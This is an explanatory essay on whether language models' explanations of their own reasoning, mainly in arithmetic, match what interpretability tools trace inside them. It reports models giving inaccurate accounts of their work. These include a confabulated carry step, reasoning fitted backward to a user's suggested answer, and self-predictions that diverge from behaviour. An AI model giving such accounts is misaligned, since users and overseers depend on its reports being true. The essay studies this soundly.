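# How training text about procedures shapes what language models say about their own thinking

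## What a model says about how it reached an answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its methods for translating, adding or summarising develop as an algorithm adjusts the program to fit a vast collection of mostly human writing, without developers specifying them. When users ask a model how it reached an answer, it almost always gives an explanation, usually a clear one in the first person. Such an explanation is a self-report, a statement that a model makes about itself. Researchers want to know whether self-reports are true and where they come from. The training text contains countless explanations of arithmetic, so a model could produce a good one without drawing on anything about its own arithmetic.

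A two-digit sum is a small example of the problem. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024, to give the answer to 36+59 in one word (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). The model answered 95. When asked how it got there, it replied that it had added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3+5+1=9).

Schools teach that method, but the researchers found a different one when they traced which internal quantities had led to 95. One path adds approximate values, something near 36 and something near 60, and gets a sum near 92. A second path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to retrieve the memorised fact that their sum ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The traced computation never carries a 1 from the ones column to the tens column, and the rough estimate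 takes the place of the carry.

The model's explanation is therefore partly right, since the pair 6 and 9 does matter, but the rest is wrong. The model did not switch to the school method for the conversation. Lindsey and colleagues traced the sum both as a bare formula and inside the dialogue, and found the same components each time. One of them, the component for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", is also active where no one is explaining a sum, such as when the model predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This intervention, a deliberate change made to see what it causes, showed that the component helps to determine the last digit.

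### Two things to learn from the same text

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain by simulating the explanations in its training data, and it learned to add through a different process, which produced the two paths.

A model learns to do sums and to explain them through the same training algorithm, so the phrase "a different process" is misleading if taken literally. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns input into output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. When a page contains "36+59=95", any internal method that produces 95 works equally well, and the model learns whichever one training happens to find. When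 a page explains the sum, the model learns to predict the words of the explanation, including those about carrying. It can keep improving at both throughout training without anything making its explanations match the method it uses.

Procedure text is text that explains how people, AI models in general or the model itself carry out a task. After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts or examples. Among other things, fine-tuning turns a predictor of web pages into an assistant that says "I". It does not necessarily fix the mismatch, because a person who grades the assistant's replies sees a correct sum and a tidy account of carrying but cannot see the two paths.

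The technical paper states this diagnosis plainly, but *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, says only that the mismatch "may reflect" it. The caution is right, because the traced computation shows that the explanation was inaccurate but not where it came from. The researchers inferred its origin from how training works. They did not change what the training text says about addition and check whether the explanation changed.

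The case also rests on a single prompt given to a model from 2024. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their examples as existence proofs, chosen because the method worked on them. The addition example shows that a model's fluent, confident account of its method can be wrong. It doesn't show how often that happens, and newer models may well differ.

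### Before the answer and after it

Claude 3.5 Haiku produced 95 in a single forward pass, which is one run of the input through the model's layers, ending in a score for every possible next token. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. Unlike the weights, activations are computed anew for each prompt, and the two addition paths are patterns among the activations for that particular sum. The explanation took many more forward passes, one for each token, and these could not affect the answer because they all came after it.

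The model's computation while answering could have influenced its later explanation, because attention layers in language models move information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. But the model could have written the explanation without any information about that computation. Like anyone who went to primary school, it could predict a schoolbook explanation from the sum, its correct result and the question "how did you get that?"

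Reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, usually called chain of thought, can change the answer, because each written step becomes input for the forward passes that follow. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, measured this effect on sums of two, four and six digits, using three versions of the open model Olmo-3 saved at successive stages of its fine-tuning. The last version was 6.2 percentage points more accurate when it reasoned in writing first than when it answered straight away. Dalton then gave each version's written reasoning to the others before they answered. All three did better with the last version's reasoning than with that of the earlier two, so the last stage of training had improved the written reasoning in a way that all three could use.

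Written reasoning can affect a model's answer and still misdescribe how the model reached it. Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. It wrote that it took the square root of 64, and the trace contained that step. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23423, which it cannot compute directly, and its text mentioned a calculator it did not have. The researchers saw no sign of any calculation, but their method is incomplete and could have missed one.

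In the third example, the same cosine was one step in a longer problem. The next step was to multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and wrote down the result, 0.8, as the value of the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model changed its reasoning to reach those too, whereas in the square-root problem it kept arriving at 8 whatever the user suggested. The written steps in the cosine problem did lead to the answer, but the model had produced them by working backward from the answer the user suggested. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) therefore allows for error in both the chain of thought and the explanation after the fact.

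When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a researcher can ask how much that text influenced the answer. An explanation written afterwards can't have influenced the answer, so the question is instead whether the computation behind the answer influenced the explanation.

### Accurate reports and grounded reports

A self-report is accurate if it matches what the model did, whatever the reason for the match. Many papers call such a report "faithful". For example, a commuter drives to the office with her mind on other things. When a colleague asks which way she came, she says the ring road, because she always takes it. She did take it that morning, so her report is accurate even though she remembers nothing of the drive.

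A report is grounded if the computation it describes causes it, so that a different computation would have led to a different report. The reading on a bathroom scale is grounded in the weight of the person standing on it, because a heavier person gets a higher number. A report can be accurate without being grounded. The commuter did take the ring road, but she might have named it even if roadworks had sent her through the town centre. A report can also be grounded but inaccurate, like the readings of a scale with a worn spring that shows two kilos too many for everybody.

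*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) counts a self-report as a success whenever it agrees with the model's observed behaviour. The agreement may come from some inner access, from hints in the prompt or from what the model has learned about language models in general, and the evaluation deliberately does not distinguish between these sources. Accuracy is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a model would change its answer under a reworded prompt. But learning from a self-report about a computation that nobody has measured also requires that whatever made the reports accurate in the measured cases still operates in the new one.

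A researcher has to know which internal steps caused an answer to establish even that the model's report of them is accurate. Finding the relevant information inside the model isn't enough, because the model may not use it. Dalton could tell from Olmo-3's activations whether a given column of a sum should receive a carry. To test whether the model used that information, Dalton tried to flip it in 64 pairs of problems where flipping one carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. The better of two methods produced the predicted answer in 12.5 percent of the pairs, and the other never did. Dalton acknowledges that the interventions may have targeted the wrong place. Still, if Olmo-3 reported that it had carried the 1, these results would show only that the model contains information about carries, not that the report was accurate.

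Psychologists call a report confabulation when it is plausible, is made without access to the process it describes, and is not intended to deceive. People confabulate too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments published by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably had not caused them. The model's claim to have carried the 1 is better described as confabulation than as a lie. To lie, the model would have to represent the two paths as its method and then conceal them, and nothing in the trace suggests that it did.

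### Where a self-report can come from

One possible source of a model's explanation is a human procedure, which the model retells in the first person. The explanation of 36+59 seems to come from such a procedure, and the pattern extends well beyond arithmetic. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a model that writes "I am uncertain about this answer" may be reproducing what people, or earlier AI systems, wrote in similar places, without having monitored anything. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses two self-reports and explains the first in the same way, as mimicry of how people report on themselves.

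A model can also apply a general theory of AI models to itself. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had replied that it predicts likely tokens from patterns in its training data, that would have been true, but equally true of every other language model. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* calls this kind of talk "self-narration" and traces it to learned conventions about how AI systems describe themselves. The full title of *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026) includes the claim that what language models say about themselves is generic.

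Such a theory can yield specific reports when the model combines it with evidence on the page. Temperature, for example, is a setting of the software that picks each next token from the model's scores, and a high temperature makes unlikely tokens more frequent and the text wilder. A model can notice that the text it has just written is wild and conclude that its temperature is high. This is the second self-report in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, which accepts it as lightweight introspection. But anyone could read the same text and draw the same conclusion. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, models predict their own temperature no better than they predict that of other models. This favours the view that they reason about language models in general, with themselves as one instance.

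A third source of a model's reports about its thinking is its internal state. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude had to think of a sport silently and then name it. Just before Claude answered, the researchers could read "Soccer" in its activations. When they replaced the soccer pattern with an equally strong one for rugby, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. The prompt and the training data were unchanged, so the different answer came from the change in activations.

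*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper behind that article, shows that the reportable part is small. It splits the internal pattern for each concept into a part that disposes the model to say particular words, which made up only 6 to 7 percent of the pattern's variation, and the remainder. Swapping the small part brought the substituted word into the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the remainder at the same strength did so in 5 percent. Arithmetic can also appear in the reportable part. While Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4+17)×2+7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared there before the answer, 49. But these results don't show how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21, which is the level at which the two paths for 36+59 operate.

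The same paper shows that a model's report can depend on an internal state while a separate process does the task, so reading a state is not the same as describing a computation. In one test, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the reportable part. The model answered French when asked to name the language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another test, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke its lines in about the right place, although no number appeared in the reportable part. When it was asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear there, and changing them changed its answer. A report is grounded in the sense used here only if the state it draws on is the one that produces the answer.

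The last source is luck, since a model that picks one of several plausible accounts will sometimes pick one that matches what it did. Suppose Claude 3.5 Haiku had said it rounded 59 up to 60 and corrected the result. That is common advice for mental arithmetic, and it is fairly close to the rough path that the researchers found. A single match like this looks the same whether or not anything inside the model led to it.

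The sources therefore have to be told apart by what happens to a report when its circumstances change.

| Source of the report | Only the training text changes | Only the computation changes | Another model answers instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retold human procedure | The report follows the new text about how people do the task | The report stays the same | A model with similar training text gives the same account |
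| A general theory of AI models | The report follows new text about AI models; text about human methods makes little difference | The report stays the same, unless the change shows in the visible output | A model with the same knowledge and the same text in view does equally well |
| A reading of internal state | The report stays the same | The report changes with the computation | The other model does worse, unless it computes the answer in the same way |
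| A guess that happens to be right | The report shifts only if other accounts become more plausible | The report stays the same, so any match is lost | The other model is right about as often |

It is hard to change only a model's computation or only its explanation. Everything a model learns goes into the same weights, so training on new text about carrying might change how the model adds as well as how it explains adding. A researcher who sees a new explanation has to check whether the addition changed too. Changing the computation can also affect the explanation through the visible answer. If an intervention makes the model wrongly answer 98, the model can fit its explanation to the 98 in the text without drawing on any internal state.

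The comparison in the last column can mislead in a different way. It tests for privileged access, an advantage in describing oneself that an equally informed outsider lacks. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the results so far as mixed. If two models add in the same way and each can report its own method correctly, each would also describe the other correctly, and the comparison would miss a real ability. The opposite error is also possible. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examines studies in which researchers train models to put activations into words and find that a model explains its own activations better than other models can. The paper attributes this to architecture, because a model's activations are already in the format its own layers use, while another model first has to learn to translate them. The advantage is real, but on this reading it is not evidence of introspection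 as psychologists understand the word.

A single report can also have several sources. In the explanation of 36+59, the order of the steps and the mention of carrying could come from schoolbooks, while the figure 15 could come from a calculation the model does as it writes. The predictions in the table would then apply to each part of the reply separately rather than to the whole.

The evidence so far about the carried 1 is that the model's report does not match the trace. This counts against the idea that the model read its own computation correctly, but it does not show whether the model retold a procedure from its training text or guessed wrong among the accounts it might have given. To find out, someone would have to change how the training text explains addition, confirm that the two paths are still in place, and ask the model again how it got 95.

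## Establishing what the model actually computes

A correct answer does not show how a system produced it. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, points out that a system that stores its answers and one that computes them can be indistinguishable over any finite range of inputs. So if a model gets a sum right and its explanation includes carrying the 1, it may or may not have done so. Researchers have to find out how the model got the sum before they can call the explanation false.

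One way to establish what a model computes is to trace the computation inside an existing model. This lets researchers study a method the model developed in ordinary training, which is the kind users ask about. But tracing is laborious, requires access to the model's activations, and recovers only part of the computation.

Another way is to build a task that nobody can solve without a particular hidden step, such as finding an entry in a table before answering a question about it. A researcher can then infer from a correct answer that the model took the step. This requires no special tools and works even when the model's internals are secret. But a step that looks unavoidable may not be. Naming the capital of the state containing Dallas seems to require the intermediate fact that Dallas is in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did take that step, but also found a direct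 link from Dallas to Austin that bypassed it. Even when a step is unavoidable, a correct answer doesn't show how the model carried it out.

The last way is to implant a rule by fine-tuning, such as a set of randomly chosen preferences. The researcher knows the rule in advance and can measure how closely the model's choices follow it. Because the rule is arbitrary, a model that states it correctly can't be repeating common knowledge. However, the model could follow the rule using many different internal methods. It may also store a freshly implanted rule differently from a skill it built up over the whole of pretraining, such as addition, so findings about the rule may not apply to the skill.

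The dispute about 36+59 is over the steps of a method that the model learned by itself, so only tracing can settle it.

### How an attribution graph is made

Besides its attention layers, a language model has multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position in the text. Their neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the MLPs with components that are easier to interpret.

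Researchers first train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. The transcoder consists of features, artificial neurons that often stand for something a person can name, such as "a number ending in 6". Training penalises it for having many features active at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

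Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model, which only approximates the original. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on half of the prompts that remained after the researchers removed the easy ones. They therefore build a corrected copy for each prompt they study. It uses the attention patterns from the original model's run, and at every layer they add the difference needed to make its activations match the original's exactly. These additions are called error nodes, and nobody can interpret them.

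With the attention patterns frozen, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is *a* × *w*, where *a* is the first feature's activation and *w* is the weight of the connection between them. Each such effect is a link, and the links arriving at a feature add up to its total input. The attribution graph is the network of these links, from the words of the prompt through the features to the possible answers. It can have millions of links, so a program prunes it, typically removing nine tenths of the nodes and losing about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph accounted for. The researchers then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

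The result describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by intervening in the original. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude 3.5 Haiku named Sacramento instead of Austin. For 36+59, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6. The path that computes the last digit stopped working, the rough estimate near 92 stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. When they instead suppressed the features for the 9 in 59, the model answered 91. That answer is harder to explain, and they warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

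### What the graphs leave out

Because the method copies the attention patterns, it can't explain them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended and gave it three options. The graph showed that the model answered B because features marking B as the correct option were active. It didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention layers. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open-source library for making such graphs, still freezes attention and lists this as an important problem to solve next. Anthropic has also released tools for tracing small open models such as Gemma-2-2b. These tools matter here because anyone can retrain an open model on altered text and then trace it again.

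The graphs have other gaps. On unusual prompts, error nodes can make up almost the whole graph. The graphs also omit features that matter because something has switched them off. Feature labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first took the feature for "6 plus 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5", and corrected the label by checking the feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Few subjects other than arithmetic allow such a complete check.

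*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the more basic objection that researchers call a transcoder faithful when its outputs match the original's, although two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Ameisen and colleagues concede this and measured how far the copy can be trusted. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over the following layers.

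The objection is therefore strong against an untested graph, but weaker against a claim that has held up when tested by an intervention in the original model. However, some agreement in these tests is automatic, because the technique holds activations in place up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer have to match the graph. This is why Lindsey and colleagues put the most weight on changes in the model's final answer.

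### Information that is present but unused

Training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some quantity from a model's activations, takes less work. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained probes to detect carries in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers. From about layer 19 onward, the probes were almost always right for every column. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that the model carries when it adds.

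But the probe may be computing the carry itself. The ones column produces a carry whenever its two digits add up to ten or more. If the activations contain both digits, a probe can learn to add them and compare the result with ten, whether or not the model ever does so. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of information that is present in the activations but does not decide the output. They had the open model Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and probed its activations just before each digit of the answer. When the model was about to write a wrong digit, the probes could recover both that digit and the correct one from the same activations.

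To show that a model uses the information, a researcher has to change it and get the predicted change in the answer. Dalton mostly failed to do this with carries in Olmo-3, and acknowledges that the model may not treat carrying as a separate step. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, succeeded with another model, Gemma-7B. They identified the two attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that most affected carrying, then stopped them from reading the digits that produce the carry. Accuracy on sums with a single carry fell from 99.3 to 1.5 percent, but only to 96.8 percent when they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layer.

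Gemma-7B's wrong answers are the best evidence that the two heads had been supplying the carry in particular. Without those heads, the model still added each column correctly but left out the carry. Damage to addition in general would have produced a mixture of errors. If this model said that it had carried the 1 in 44+28, that part of its report would be true.

### When the test changes the mechanism

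Interventions can also mislead, because a model may work differently once someone has interfered with it. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied the open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B as it added three-digit numbers in writing. For 111+435, it would write 111+400=511, then 511+30=541, then add the 5. The researchers changed a digit in one step, for instance turning 511 into 611, and checked whether the next result changed to match. It did 39.3 percent of the time, averaged over the steps. On a simple reading, the model mostly doesn't use its written work.

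Further tests of the second addition step showed that this reading is too simple. When the researchers altered a digit in that step, the result followed the change in only 21.1 percent of cases. When they also forced the model to use attention patterns from unaltered runs, the figure rose to 73.3 percent. To check that forcing a pattern did not itself cause the rise, they imposed patterns from other altered runs, and the figure was 14.7 percent. So altering the digit had shifted the model's attention in a way that reduced its reliance on the altered step. In an unaltered run, the step probably matters much more than the 21.1 percent figure suggests.

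A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use something. An intervention can also make an unimportant component look important. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this happened because the intervention activated a pathway that normally plays no part. Freezing attention, as Ameisen and colleagues do, prevents the first kind of distortion, but it also hides any change in attention that is part of the mechanism. Researchers can reduce the risk by keeping interventions close to naturally occurring values and checking whether different methods agree.

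### Models add in different ways

Early work on addition used tiny networks. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer model only on addition and found that it handled the digits in parallel, using different procedures for different positions. In 2024 Nikankin and colleagues described a messier method in general language models, a "bag of heuristics" in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and together favour the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues found much the same in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where hardly any of the model's features represented the complete answer before the last layers.

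*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a number's size with its position on several circles. On a circle of period 10, for example, 6, 16 and 36 share a position, as they would on a clock with ten hours. In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 combine the helices of the two numbers being added into the helix of their sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

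*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, describes a similar mechanism in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. To add 6 and 8, the model separately computes the sum's positions on circles of period 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. These positions, together with those on larger circles, identify the sum as 14. The model uses the same mechanism for calendar arithmetic. To find the month six months after August, it computes 8+6, gets 14, and converts that to February.

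*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht et al., 2026), the paper behind the article, traces the mechanism to 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and limits its claim to that model. Goodfire also admits that the interventions used to confirm the mechanism set values many times larger than those that occur naturally, which calls for caution given Kang and colleagues' findings. If the account is right, the model doesn't pass a carry from one column to the next, because the larger circles already contain the tens.

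These descriptions overlap. Ameisen and colleagues see the rough and exact paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku as variants of the helix idea, although some of the model's features, such as one for results beginning with 9, don't fit on any circle. Models also differ for practical reasons, such as how they split numbers into tokens. Llama 3 usually writes a three-digit number as a single token, so it has to work out all three digits at once. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write one digit at a time from left to right, although carries move from right to left.

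### What mistakes reveal

The sum 345+257 shows why the direction matters. From left to right, its columns add up to 5, 9 and 12. Someone who carries starts on the right, writes the 2 from 12 and carries the 1 to the tens, making 10. They then write 0 and carry 1 to the hundreds, making 6, so the answer is 602. A model that writes the answer from left to right has to choose between 5 and 6 for the first digit before it has written the others.

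*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B look only one column ahead when adding. This is usually enough, because a column that adds up to 8 or less can't produce a carry, and one that adds up to 10 or more always does. If the column adds up to exactly 9, the carry depends on the column after it. In 345+257, the middle column adds up to 9, so a model with one-digit lookahead has to guess whether the first digit is 5 or 6. If it guesses 5, it will still get the other two digits right and answer 502.

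A single answer of 502 is weak evidence, because a person who forgets a carry can make the same mistake. A second addition problem, 256+142, separates the two methods because its tens also add up to 9 but no column produces a carry.

| Method | Possible answers to 345+257 | Possible answers to 256+142 |
|---|---|---|
| Full carrying | 602 | 398 |
| Carrying, with one carry forgotten | 592 or 502 | 398 |
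| One-digit lookahead | 602 or 502 | 398 or 498 |

Baeumel and colleagues tested both models on five sets of 100 problems, each set with a different pattern of carries. As lookahead predicts, the models usually got the first digit right but struggled in the two sets where the middle column added up to 9, whether or not a carry was due.

Their other argument is less convincing. They calculate that lookahead should get the first digit right 97.4 percent of the time, close to the 94.6 to 98.0 percent they measured. The calculation treats all 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, as equally common. But 9 is the most common sum of two random digits, with a chance of one in ten, so the prediction should be about 95 percent. Mistral-7B's score of 94.6 percent without an example in the prompt is consistent with that, but Gemma-7B did better than the heuristic should.

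Wang and colleagues' experiments on the internals of the same two models support the lookahead account. They identified attention heads that read the digits of the next column. In Mistral-7B, copying a single head's information about a carry from one problem to another shifted the probability of the matching answer by up to 50 percentage points when the carry came from the next column. The largest shift was about 2 points when the carry came from two columns away, as in 345+257.

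Wen and colleagues explain similar mistakes in Qwen3-4B differently, proposing that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry. For the hundreds digit of 345+257, the potential is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. For 256+142, it is 9/10 + 8/100 = 0.98, so the carry is 0. Both values are so close to 1 that a little noise can move the estimate to the wrong side, which gives 502 and 498, the same errors as in the table. A sum such as 340+260 would distinguish the two explanations. Its tens digits add up to 10, so one-digit lookahead always gets the first digit right, but its potential is exactly 1.00, where noise is most likely to cause an error.

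Researchers can study a model's mistakes even when they can't see its internals. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models of 2024 and 2025 to add numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Sometimes the models lined the two numbers up wrongly. Other times they carried when a column came to 9 or failed to carry when it came to 10. Together, these alignment and carrying errors explained 87.9 percent of the mistakes of Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4 percent of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9 percent of those of GPT-5. Carrying errors were the more common kind in Claude Opus 4.1, and they fit both one-digit lookahead and a noisy carry potential. Error patterns can therefore rule out some methods, but they don't show which of the remaining methods a model uses.

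### Is the textbook account true at a higher level?

Someone might object that Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of 36+59 was less detailed than the trace but not false. It is true to say that a pocket calculator multiplied 12 by 7, even though it works in binary. Any method that arrives at 95 has to account for 6 and 9 making more than ten, and "I carried the 1" is the ordinary way to describe that. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) gives the objection some support by noting that researchers' phrase "the addition circuit" covers several parallel computations, so their descriptions simplify too.

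If the phrase means only that the model accounted for the extra ten, it is true of every correct method and doesn't identify the one the model used. The objection is more interesting if it makes a testable claim. A textbook account can be a true high-level description if the model has internal states that function as the textbook steps. One of these states has to act as the carry, so that switching it off lowers the next digit by one and changes nothing else. Gemma-7B comes close to meeting this condition for single carries but not for longer chains of carries, even when its answer is right.

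The published interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku are less decisive on this point than they may seem. Suppressing the 6 gave 98, and swapping in the component for 9 plus 9 turned the year 1995 into 1998. But 9 plus 9 is also more than ten, so the textbook method would still carry a 1 and give the same two results. A better test would swap in the component for a pair that doesn't produce a carry, such as 1 plus 2. The textbook method would then turn 95 into 83, because the tens would lose their carry, while the two paths would give 93, the number ending in 3 closest to the rough estimate of 92.

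The evidence against the textbook account is instead that the paths are separate. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the last digit of either number, the rough estimate hardly changed, although carrying would require the ones digits to affect the tens. Mistakes on new problems could add to this evidence. If the model combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit, its answers should sometimes be wrong by ten in either direction, even on sums that involve no carry, whereas if it used the textbook method and sometimes failed to carry, its wrong answers should only be too low.

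To judge a self-report fairly, a researcher has to choose the level of description before looking at the results. That means listing the internal states the report implies and stating how changing each one should affect the answer.

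## Collecting the report and comparing it with an outsider's guess

A researcher can easily get a model to describe its method, because models answer nearly any question about themselves. But the description depends on when the researcher asks, how the question is worded and what else the model can see. Even a description that matches the measured computation may prove little, because someone who knew nothing about that particular model might have guessed it.

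### When to ask, and what about

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) set out how psychologists should question people about how they solve problems. They separate concurrent reports, which people give while working, from retrospective ones, which people give afterwards. In their view, people can report reliably on whatever they are attending to, because it is already in short-term memory and they only have to put it into words. Later, people have to rely on recall, and where that fails they infer what they must have done.

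Timing also matters for a language model, but for other reasons. Someone who asks the model how it will work out an answer before it gives one is asking for a prediction. An explanation given afterwards may draw on the earlier computation, but only in the same conversation. If someone asks in a new conversation how the model adds two-digit numbers, it has no computation of 36+59 to draw on. If it gives the same explanation in both conversations, the computation probably contributed little to that explanation. The comparison works only if the new conversation leaves out the sum, because the same model reading the same text computes much the same activations again.

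Ericsson and Simon also warn against general questions. Experimenters often wait until the end of a session with many trials to ask participants how they did the tasks. People who can't recall the individual trials have to assemble an answer from whatever they do remember.

Yes-or-no questions are risky for a related reason. Someone who agrees that they split a problem into subgoals may only find it plausible that they did. Memory is a more likely explanation if they name particular subgoals that fit the other evidence about their solution. With 36+59, a model's agreement that it had "estimated the total" would give the researcher almost no information. An unprompted mention of a rough total near 92 would be much more informative, because neither the answer nor the schoolbook method contains that number.

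The researcher also has to decide whether the model sees its answer while explaining it. If it does, the model can work out which explanation would fit, just as anyone could work out the sorting rule from a list of numbers in ascending order. Hiding the answer prevents this, but then the model may describe how it would do the task now rather than how it did it before. The safest approach is to ask both ways, and also to ask for the rule without giving an example.

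### Wording that suggests an answer

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether a description irrelevant to a task can change what models say while doing it. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt and gave a new requirement each time. Nobody told them the task was impossible. With every action, they had to label their current state and rate how unpleasant it was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

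In half of the 80 runs of the main experiment, the models could also use a tool that supposedly reset their processing and cleared strain. In the other half, they had a tool for checking the system's status instead. Neither tool changed the task. After using the reset tool, the models lowered their next rating by 1.17 points on average, with individual models ranging from 0.38 (GPT-5.1) to 1.52 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The status check had a smaller effect on every model and none on Claude Opus 4.5.

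This before-and-after comparison is weaker than it looks, because the models chose when to use the tools. The reset tool's description recommended it for moments of "elevated processing strain", and unusually high ratings tend to fall again anyway. The status check doesn't fully control for this, because the models had no such reason to save it for those moments. Comparing whole runs avoids the problem. Ratings rose as rejections accumulated, but for all four models they rose less in the runs with the reset tool. The rise for Grok 4 was 1.26 points instead of 2.78, while the difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro was slight.

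Szeider then varied the tool's description and the message it returned separately. A soothing description with a neutral message lowered ratings by 1.29 points, about as much as a soothing description and message together. The models therefore seem to respond mainly to what the description leads them to expect, although for Gemini 2.5 Pro the message alone had an equally large effect. Szeider also tested telling the models to ignore soothing language and rate only their progress. The ratings of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still fell after a reset. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to allow a conclusion.

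Szeider compares the result to a placebo. A patient who reports less pain after taking a sugar pill is telling the truth, because expecting relief has changed how they feel. The description may likewise have changed something inside the models that they then reported correctly, or it may have changed only the reports. We can't tell which from behaviour alone, but either way the ratings are a poor guide to how the task is going.

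The same ambiguity arises with questions about method. If a prompt mentions carrying and the model then says that it carried, the mention may have changed how the model explained its answer, how it added, or both. Psychologists who study human arithmetic also face this problem. Kirk and Ashcraft (2001) found in *Telling stories* that instructions can change the arithmetic strategies that adults report.

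A more precise question isn't always better. *Strangers to Themselves*, which compares models' predictions about their own behaviour with what they do, includes an exam that gives the most points for an option the model believes to be wrong. When the question only outlined this setup, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted on average that it would choose that option 75 percent of the time. When the question spelled out that this meant picking a wrong answer for points, the average prediction dropped to 0.

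Asking the same question again doesn't expose such problems. In *Strangers to Themselves*, the models' predictions were very consistent when the question was repeated, with reliabilities between 0.8 and 0.95 (1 is perfect), yet they hardly matched the models' behaviour. It is more useful to prepare several wordings before seeing any results and to publish how much the answers differ between them.

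### People explain themselves as observers would

Even if a report holds up when the wording changes, its accuracy may come from common knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, showed how to test for this by asking outsiders to guess.

In one of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words. A pair such as "ocean" and "moon" made them more likely to say "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

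When the experimenters asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. But the students still didn't know which answers had been affected. For some answers, nobody reported an influence although there had been one, while for another, more than twice as many students reported an influence as the pairs could have affected. A leading question can therefore get people to give the right explanation without knowing that it is right.

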